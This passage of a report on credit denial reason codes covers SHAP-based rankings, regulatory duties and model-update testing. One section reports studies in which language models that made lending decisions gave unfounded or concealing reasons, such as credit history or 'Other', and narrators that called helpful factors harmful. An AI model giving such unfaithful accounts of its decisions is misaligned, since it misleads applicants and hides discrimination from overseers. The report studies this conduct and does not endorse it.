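| Dataset and model | No single change works | SHAP notice lists nothing that works alone | Same, among people with a single change that works |
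| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home equity, logistic regression | 59% | 77% | 45% |
| Home equity, boosted trees | 75% | 82% | 30% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit, boosted trees | 32% | 99% | 99% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 28% | 47% | 27% |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 24% | 43% | 25% |

The ranking causes only part of the problem. In the home equity data, most people needed several changes at once or couldn't get approved at all, so no set of four reasons could have included a single change that would get them approved. The German results are extreme because the researchers treated only 9 of the 36 features as changeable. When they removed the unchangeable features before ranking, the share of useless notices fell to about two-thirds.

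These figures probably overstate the problem for notices that use grouped reason codes. Someone who pays down a credit card may improve several related inputs together, whereas the test changed one feature at a time, apart from the knock-on effects in its rules. On the other hand, the rules excluded only plainly impossible changes, so a higher income counted as an available change even for people with no prospect of one.

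A reason can also point an applicant in the wrong direction. In a version of Give Me Some Credit with exact amounts, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The boosted-tree model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. For another applicant, who earned 4,100 a month, the only income change that would have led to approval was a drop of at least 581. Lenders can rule out such cases by making the model monotonic in income and utilisation, as Nair and colleagues recommend.

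### Reasons for the decision and advice for next time

A lender can reply that the law requires a denial notice to explain the decision but doesn't require it to give advice. Shanklin and colleagues likewise read Regulation B as requiring the stated reasons to be accurate about the model, partly because a lender could otherwise hide discrimination behind a harmless reason. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a path to approval within a year goes beyond current law.

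An example from Cheon and colleagues supports this reply, although they use it to make a different point. In the example, a model rejects everyone aged 60 or over, regardless of savings. Those applicants can't change anything that would get them approved, but an accurate list of reasons would still include age.

The reply settles what belongs on the notice, but it doesn't make the notice good advice, even though the notice is partly meant to educate applicants. We don't know how much applicants would gain from separate, tested suggestions, because these experiments fed altered records to a model and didn't follow real people who received a notice, changed something and applied again.

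### When a language model decides and chooses the codes

A large language model can make a lending decision and give the reason codes in the same answer. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested this with 8,373 real mortgage applications that American lenders had denied in 2023. The applications all came from neighbourhoods that were majority Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% Asian.

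The researchers showed each application to the models twice, once in its original form and once with the neighbourhood's relative income and minority share replaced by those of a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant and loan details stayed the same. The models had to approve or deny the application and, if they denied it, choose from the nine standard codes that lenders use to report mortgage denials to the government.

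They tested four small open models, one of them adapted for finance. Three denied the original version significantly more often in most comparisons, by up to 20.6 percentage points. The fourth, Mistral-7B, denied the two versions at almost the same rate, but its reason codes for them differed sharply. The table shows some of the clearest differences in the codes for applications that the model denied in both versions.

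| Code | Model and neighbourhoods | Original version | White-neighbourhood version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit history | Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Black, Georgia | 52.6% | 45.9% |
| Collateral | Llama-3.1-8B, Hispanic, New York | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Other | Mistral-7B, Hispanic, New York | 51.3% | 7.7% |

The ratio of the loan to the property's value was identical in both versions, so the direct evidence about collateral hadn't changed. The models received no information about anyone's credit history, but the finance model still gave it as a reason in nearly half of these denials, even for the White-neighbourhood version. A lender that gave applicants that reason would violate Regulation B.

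Instructions to avoid bias had mixed effects. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood, the average gap in its denial rates fell from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but the model began to give credit history as a reason more often for the original version. When they told the models to comply with the ECOA, "Other", a reason an applicant can't check or dispute, was significantly more common for the original version in 35 of 60 comparisons, up from 20.

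The codes also matched the real lenders' codes poorly, with an average overlap of 0.21 to 0.40 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. That result is hard to interpret because the lenders had credit scores, savings and other information that the models lacked. Larger models might also do better, and the researchers didn't use the prompt format that each model was trained on.

The codes could reveal a difference but also hide the real cause of a decision. If a model denied only the original version, the neighbourhood information must have caused the denial, since nothing else had changed. But none of the nine codes mentions the neighbourhood, so the closest available reason was "Other".

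A code chosen by a language model is therefore a different kind of evidence from one calculated from a score. Anyone with the same model, method and reference can recalculate a contribution, and Baseline Shapley assigns no contribution to an input that the model never receives. A language model generates its codes as more text after the decision, and nothing in the process makes them match whatever produced that decision. Agarwal and colleagues used settings that give the same answer to the same prompt every time, so the codes were repeatable, but the credit history reasons still had no basis in the application.

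A lender could also calculate reasons for a language model's decisions by applying Baseline Shapley to the model's probability of answering "deny". Only six details varied between the applications in this study, so the calculation would take 64 runs for each reference applicant.

### When a language model only writes the explanation

It is safer to use a language model only to turn calculated contributions into readable text, because the lender can check the text against the numbers. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, did this for 100 unfavourable decisions in each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. A random forest made the predictions, and five language models wrote explanations from each person's details and three largest SHAP values. The table shows how accurately the language models reported those values for the German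 Credit dataset.

| Language model | Applicant's details correct | Direction of effect correct | Place in the ranking correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |

In 86% of the errors of direction across the four datasets, a language model presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors "plausible falsehoods". In German Credit, for example, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, but GPT-4o mini always described it as a problem. Lenders can prevent most errors of direction by removing favourable factors from the list before giving it to the language model. The researchers didn't do this because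 they selected factors by absolute size.

Errors in the ranking would remain, and they matter because the FCRA requires an ordered list of key factors. They can also affect some groups more than others. GPT-4o mini tended to put the checking account first regardless of how much it contributed. The checking account was the largest factor for 57% of men but 38% of women, so the model identified the top factor correctly for 90% of men and 65% of women.

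Hiding sex, age and other protected characteristics from the language model removed most differences in tone and in which details the explanations covered, but it didn't fix errors like this one, which came from the applicants' financial details. With these characteristics hidden, the researchers found no significant differences between groups for the two most accurate models, though samples of 100 could be too small to detect slight ones.

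Upstart's plan avoids much of this risk. A language model would draft one sentence for each group of inputs, and a person would review it before use. The ranking software would then choose from the approved sentences, so no language model would write new text for each applicant.

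## What supervisors have found, and how to govern codes that change

Supervisors can compare the model a lender uses with the letters it sent, which outside researchers can almost never do. But supervisors have published little about the results. The clearest findings on reason codes are in the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), which briefly summarizes examinations of unnamed lenders.

### What examiners and a state attorney general found

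Some examinations covered car lenders that used machine-learning models, sometimes with more than a thousand inputs. These lenders hadn't checked whether their process for selecting reasons was accurate, and examiners told them to test and validate it. By January 2025 the lenders had rewritten their policies and submitted reports on their testing, which the examiners were still reviewing.

The CFPB found that the lenders couldn't show their reasons were right. It didn't identify any particular applicant who had received a wrong reason, or say how many notices might have been wrong or what kind of test would be good enough. The agency cited Circular 2022-03 for the point that lenders must be able to validate such methods. It withdrew the circular four months later, but the duty to give accurate reasons still applies.

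Examiners also visited credit card lenders, where they found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. They used open-source software to build alternative versions of the lenders' models, keeping the same type of algorithm. For most of the models, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities while predicting about as well. Most evidence that different models can be equally accurate comes from public datasets, so an example from real lenders is useful. The CFPB didn't compare the reason codes the two sets of models would have produced. But a lender that adopted one of the alternatives to reduce disparities would have a good justification for the switch, which would probably change some applicants' reason codes.

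Massachusetts acted on similar concerns in July 2025, when its Attorney General's Office alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that Earnest Operations had failed to reduce the risk of its AI underwriting models harming non-White and non-citizen applicants. One allegation, listed in Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, concerned the cohort default rate, the rate at which a college's former students default on their loans.

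Applicants can't change how other students at their college repaid their loans, and a denial notice that cited only "education" would conceal what the lender had scored. If the college's default rate was a principal reason for the denial, Regulation B would require the lender to identify it, and the applicant could then question it. But if the rate ranked fifth for most people, it could influence thousands of decisions without appearing in many letters. A lender therefore can't use its list of stated reasons to check whether its inputs are fair. The settlement also requires Earnest to maintain a detailed governance structure, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025).

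### One mortgage applicant, several scores

In the mortgage market, a borrower's codes can change because the lender has switched to another company's score. For about two decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many American mortgages, relied on older FICO models known as Classic FICO. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, approved FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 as successors in October 2022. In July 2025 it announced that lenders would be able to choose VantageScore 4.0 for loans they sell to the two companies.

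Classic FICO mainly uses the balances on the current credit report, while both successors also use about two years of past balances. Suppose two borrowers each owe $4,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit. A year ago, the first owed $4,900 and the second owed $500. If their reports are otherwise the same, Classic FICO treats them alike. The newer models can treat the second borrower's growing debt as a sign of higher risk, so balances may move up that borrower's list of key factors and down the first borrower's.

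Mortgage lenders also commonly get a score from each of the three national credit bureaus and use the middle one, so a change of score can change which bureau's file supplies the codes. The scores below are invented.

| Bureau | Classic FICO | Newer score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equifax | 640 | 655 |
| Experian | **652** | 671 |
| TransUnion | 661 | **668** |

The lender's key factors come from Experian's file in the first case and TransUnion's in the second. If only TransUnion has a record of a particular late payment, that payment could appear on the second list even if both scoring models weighted late payments the same way.

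Approved borrowers can see these changes too. The FCRA requires mortgage lenders that use credit scores to give applicants their scores and key factors, whether or not the loan is approved. Someone who applies to two lenders in the same week could so receive two different lists. The borrower can check the name of the score, the bureau and the date on each disclosure to see whether they explain the difference.

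### Guidance for banks

In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their main guidance on managing models, which dated from 2011, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They ask banks to understand a model's limits, test the model before use, monitor it afterwards and have independent experts challenge it.

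The guidance covers statistical models and machine learning, but not generative or agentic AI, so it covers a boosted-tree credit model. It probably also covers a Shapley calculation, because the agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It probably doesn't cover the table that matches each code to a sentence, because the agencies exclude simple rule-based software. A bank that validated only what the guidance covers could therefore test its ranking thoroughly and never check the sentences that applicants read.

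The definition of model risk also fits reason codes poorly. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies define it as the potential for adverse financial consequences, but the applicant bears most of the harm from a wrong reason. The agencies add that models built to meet regulatory requirements generally carry more risk than others. That would be a good argument for a bank's compliance staff to use if the modelling team considered reason codes too minor to test.

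Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of the law, such as sending inaccurate denial notices.

At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinded its older instructions on credit scoring (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) had recommended that banks keep a log of events that might affect a model, such as a change in lending strategy, and noted that many didn't. It also told banks to show how any changes to their models affected performance. A bank that used a model in a new market was to test it there beforehand or soon afterwards, for example within three months. These instructions concerned how well models predicted default, but they would work equally well for reason codes.

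On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for examining banks' use of AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. The framework mentions credit decisions and fraud detection, but a footnote keeps non-generative models under the April guidance. A bank that calculates its reasons with TreeSHAP and has a language model write the letter could therefore need to consult both documents for one notice.

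The framework is not binding either, but Schroeder (2026) reported in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks usually follow such guidance closely. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that banks reassess each use of AI after a material change and get approval at important stages. A new code table could reasonably count as a material change, since it can alter every denial letter.

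Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the OCC's AI framework fails to protect borrowers from denials without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). It has also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. The guarantee would add little for denied applicants, because the ECOA already entitles them to specific reasons. Audits would add much more, because applicants can't tell whether the reasons in a letter are the right ones.

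Better Markets also argues, with some justification, that the OCC is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category and doesn't require banks to set a separate limit on the AI risk they will accept. Yet Morrison Foerster lists setting such a limit among the things a bank's board may do.

The table separates the duties that bind lenders from the advice.

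| Source | Who it applies to | Is it binding? | What it means for changed codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECOA and Regulation B | Lenders generally | Yes | Reasons must be accurate for the decision the lender made |
| FCRA | Lenders that use credit scores | Yes | Key factors must be in order for the score disclosed |
| April 2026 model guidance | Mainly banks with over $30 billion | No | Test the method, assign responsibility and monitor changes |
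| OCC's November 2026 framework | Examiners of national banks, mainly for generative and agentic AI | No | Consider a fresh review after a material change |

Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that by mid-2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine bank examination, mostly to gather facts. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. None of the documents above sets a limit on how many reason codes may change when a bank updates a model.

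### Why a code changed

A changed reason code can be an error, a legitimate effect of a new model, or noise, and a lender can't tell which just by comparing the old and new lists of codes. It can usually find out by rerunning the old denial and changing one part of the system at a time.

1. Rerun the old version with the original data and settings. If the list doesn't match the letter, the lender has lost some of its records or made an error.
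2. Change only the random seed. Any difference is noise from the calculation.
3. Restore the seed and replace only the model. A difference here may be a legitimate effect, a fault in the new model or ordinary variation from retraining.
4. Restore the model and replace only the reference group, then only the grouping of inputs, then only the code table.

The effects of changing the model and the reference group may not add up. Suppose that a new model alone changes 10% of first reasons and a new reference group alone changes 12%. Together they might change only 15%, because one change sometimes reverses the other. A lender that introduces both on the same day should run all four combinations of old and new models and reference groups.

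An old denial letter isn't wrong just because a new version of the model lists different reasons. But if the lender discovers that the old version misread a column of data, some of the letters based on it may have been wrong when they were sent.

Under Regulation B, an inadvertent error in a notice is not a violation if the lender can show that it was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. The lender must correct the error as soon as possible after discovering it. The official commentary gives calculation errors and computer malfunctions as examples, but excludes errors of legal judgement. The exception would probably cover a reversed plus or minus sign, but probably not a deliberate decision to calculate reasons from a different model.

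### Replaying 10,000 denials

A lender can measure the effect of a model update before any applicant receives a new letter. In this invented example, a lender plans to replace version 1 of its model with version 2. It has the records of 10,000 people whom version 1 denied over the past year, each with at least four adverse factors in both versions. It keeps the reference group, factors and code table the same.

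The lender first reruns version 1. For 9,990 people, the reasons match the letters exactly. The other 10 had errors on their credit reports that the bureau later corrected, and the lender had overwritten the original data. After it restores that data from a backup, all 10,000 lists match.

Version 2 would approve 1,000 of these people, so they would have no denial reasons to compare. The results for the other 9,000 are below. "Same four reasons" means the same set in any order.

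| | Same four reasons | Different set of four | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same first reason | 6,300 | 1,800 | 8,100 |
| Different first reason | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Total | 6,840 | 2,160 | 9,000 |

The first reason changed for 10% of people, and the set of four reasons changed for 24%. Both changed for 360 people, so 30% had at least one of these changes. These counts ignore swaps between the second and third reasons, which make no difference to an ECOA list. If the model's output is also a credit score under the FCRA, the lender should count changes anywhere in the order.

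To separate near-ties from large shifts, the lender needs to know how much the factors' contributions normally move. It retrains version 1 twenty times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and records how far the gap between competing factors moves. In 95% of cases, the gap moves by 3 points or less. For each reason that left a list, the lender then calculates how far the gap between that reason and its replacement moved. The first row below shows the invented applicant from the start of the report.

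| Reason that left | Reason that replaced it | Gap before | Gap after | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past-due payments: 17 to 16 | Accounts with balances: 16 to 18 | 1 ahead | 2 behind | 3 |
| Past-due payments: 30 to 12 | Number of inquiries: 15 to 19 | 15 ahead | 7 behind | 22 |

The first change is a near-tie and the second is a large shift. If an applicant has more than one new reason, the lender uses the largest movement between any reason that left the list and any that joined it. It makes the same comparison when the first reason changes.

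| Type of change | Near-ties | Large shifts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different first reason | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| Different set of four | 1,620 | 540 | 2,160 |

Three-quarters of the changed sets, or 1,620 files, are near-ties that the lender can't distinguish from the effects of retraining. This doesn't prove that chance caused them, since a better model can also have small effects. Reviewing them all by hand would be a poor use of time, so the lender should concentrate on the 540 large shifts.

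In 410 of those cases, "past-due payments" disappeared from the list. All 410 people had applied through the same group of shops. The lender finds that the new data feed leaves their late payments blank, and version 2 treats a blank as a perfect record. This error would have affected decisions as well as letters, because some of the 1,000 people whom version 2 would have approved had the same blanks. The lender therefore has to fix the feed and repeat the whole test.

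The other 130 large shifts occurred because version 2 uses two years of card balances, while version 1 used only the latest figure. The new reasons match the applicants' histories, so the lender can accept these changes even though they are much larger than those in the near-ties.

The test includes only people whom version 1 denied, so the lender should add a sample of past approvals to find those whom version 2 would newly reject. A rare factor can also disappear while barely affecting the totals. If bankruptcy was the first reason for only 20 people, losing all 20 would change the overall result by about 0.2 percentage points. The lender should therefore count how often each code appears as well as how many lists change.

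### Checks by group and tests with known answers

An average of 24% can conceal large differences between groups. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,000 applicants have credit histories shorter than three years. The set of reasons changed for 760 of them (38%) and for 1,400 of the other 7,000 (20%). People with short histories may have more near-ties because their files contain less information, but the lender should still check whether version 2 handles missing data badly.

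Lenders can make the same comparison by age, which they usually know. Comparing racial groups is harder because Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race, except for mortgages and in some other cases. Lenders that test for racial differences often estimate race from names and addresses, and errors in those estimates can hide a real difference. A higher rate of change in one group doesn't prove discrimination, and even if the rates are equal, both versions could rely on the same unfair input.

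A replay can show that two versions agree but not that either is right. To test accuracy, the lender can invent applicants whose correct results it already knows. For example, it can take a reference profile and worsen only the card balance. Baseline Shapley should then assign the whole gap between the two scores to card balances and zero to every other factor. Next, the lender can worsen two factors together and calculate each factor's share by hand, making the changes in both orders. If the software passes, the lender can repeat the test for each code and read the finished letters, which would also reveal errors in the table that matches codes to sentences.

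These artificial cases can expose faulty software, but they can't show that the lender chose a sensible reference group. The lender also has to repeat its tests when it uses a method for a different product. A method that works for credit cards may work poorly for car loans if the car-loan model has many more overlapping inputs. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) similarly recommends validating explanation methods in the contexts where lenders apply them.

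### Who approves a new code table

Neither the ECOA nor the FCRA names a person who must approve reason codes. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies recommend clear responsibilities and independent challenge, and warn about conflicts of interest between those who build models and those who validate them. A sensible arrangement would divide the work in the following way:

- The modelling team proposes which inputs belong to each factor.
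- Compliance staff check that each sentence is specific and accurately describes those inputs.
- A validator outside the modelling team replays past denials and tests the letters.
- A named executive approves the release and can delay it.

A small lender may not have four separate people for these jobs, but the person who wrote the table shouldn't be the only one to check it.

The code table needs its own version number because it can change when the model doesn't. For instance, a lender might split "credit utilisation" into separate codes for high balances and low limits. The scores and decisions would stay the same, but each new factor would contribute less than the old one, and both might fall below the cut-off for reported reasons. A team that treated this as a change of wording would miss its effect on the ranking.

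Vendors create a similar problem, because a bureau may update its score or codes and the lender might never see the calculation. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that banks may not receive a vendor's code or data, but still expect them to understand and monitor the product. A lender could require the vendor to give notice before changing a table and to supply both the old and new codes for a sample of applicants. The lender could then run most of the replay test without access to the model.

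### Which version to keep, and for how long

If an applicant disputes a denial, the lender needs to reproduce the version of the system that made the decision, including the data as they stood that day, because the current version can't show whether an old letter was accurate. If the lender reconsiders the application under the current version, it is making a new decision and may have to give the applicant a new set of reasons.

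Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for at least 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. The lender must keep the application, other recorded information it used to evaluate the applicant, copies of the written notice and reasons, and any written complaint from the applicant alleging a violation. For business credit, the period is generally 12 months, with shorter periods for some larger businesses. A lender that learns it is under investigation, or receives notice of a lawsuit under the ECOA, must keep the relevant records until the case ends.

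The official commentary lets a lender with a computerised system discard its copy of a notice if it can regenerate all the relevant information promptly. But a lender that updates its models often may be unable to regenerate the list of reasons it sent if it has deleted the old reference group. Saving the letter itself is cheap and avoids this problem.

The record-keeping rule doesn't specifically mention reference groups, random seeds or old versions of the model. A lender could keep everything on the regulation's list and still be unable to show how it chose the reasons. A more useful record for each denial would include these items:

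- the exact inputs, score, contributions and letter
- the model version and approval threshold
- the attribution software, its settings and any random seed
- the reference records or a permanent copy of them
- the grouping of inputs, code table and tie rule
- the dates when each version was in use and who approved it

Most of these items are the same for thousands of applicants, so the lender can store them once and put the version numbers in each person's file.

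Twenty-five months may also be too short a retention period to protect the lender, because applicants generally have five years to sue under the ECOA. If a lender sent a denial on 1 March 2027, it could ordinarily discard the records after 1 April 2029, but the applicant could still sue until 1 March 2032. Keeping personal data longer creates privacy and security risks, so a lender might keep the model files for five years and limit access to applicants' records.

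### When stability makes reasons less accurate

Some ways of making codes stable don't reduce accuracy. For example, exact calculation removes sampling noise, and merging several measures of the same late payment prevents them from swapping ranks. A fixed random seed makes a letter reproducible but doesn't remove the noise, so the lender should use more samples before fixing the seed.

Other methods of limiting code changes can make the reasons false. A lender might keep using version 1 to choose the codes after version 2 starts making the decisions. Few codes would change, but they would describe a model no longer in use for decisions. A lender might also forbid its modelling team from changing more than 5% of codes in an update. If version 2 detects a real problem that version 1 missed, the team could meet that limit only by altering the model or hiding the new reason. Such a limit works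 better as a trigger for investigation than as a condition for release.

Tie rules need the same care. Suppose a lender decides to keep the previous version's reason whenever the fourth and fifth factors are within 3 points of each other. The invented applicant's old list included past-due payments. Under the new model, accounts with balances contribute 18 points, recently opened accounts 17, and past-due payments 16. The rule would keep past-due payments and omit recently opened accounts, which would be wrong on the FCRA's list of key factors because 17 is more than 16. The lender can avoid the conflict on the ECOA list by giving all five reasons.

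When factors tie exactly, the lender has more freedom. It could favour the one the applicant can check on a credit report, since an error there is easier to correct. It should write the rule down before seeing the results and apply it to everyone. Otherwise staff could choose the less embarrassing reason each time and call it a tie-break.

A lender that wants consistent reason codes can choose, between two equally accurate and equally fair models, the one whose reasons change less from the previous version. Those reasons will still be true of the model it uses. But consistency shouldn't outweigh fairness. The less discriminatory models that the CFPB's examiners found at credit card lenders might have changed many codes, and a lender that always preferred to keep its existing codes could reject such a model.

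Applicants who apply twice with the same record will still sometimes get different reasons. Neither the ECOA nor the FCRA requires the lender to explain the difference, but the lender could say in the second letter that it has changed its scoring model since the last application. The applicant would then know that the new reasons don't necessarily mean their credit file has changed.
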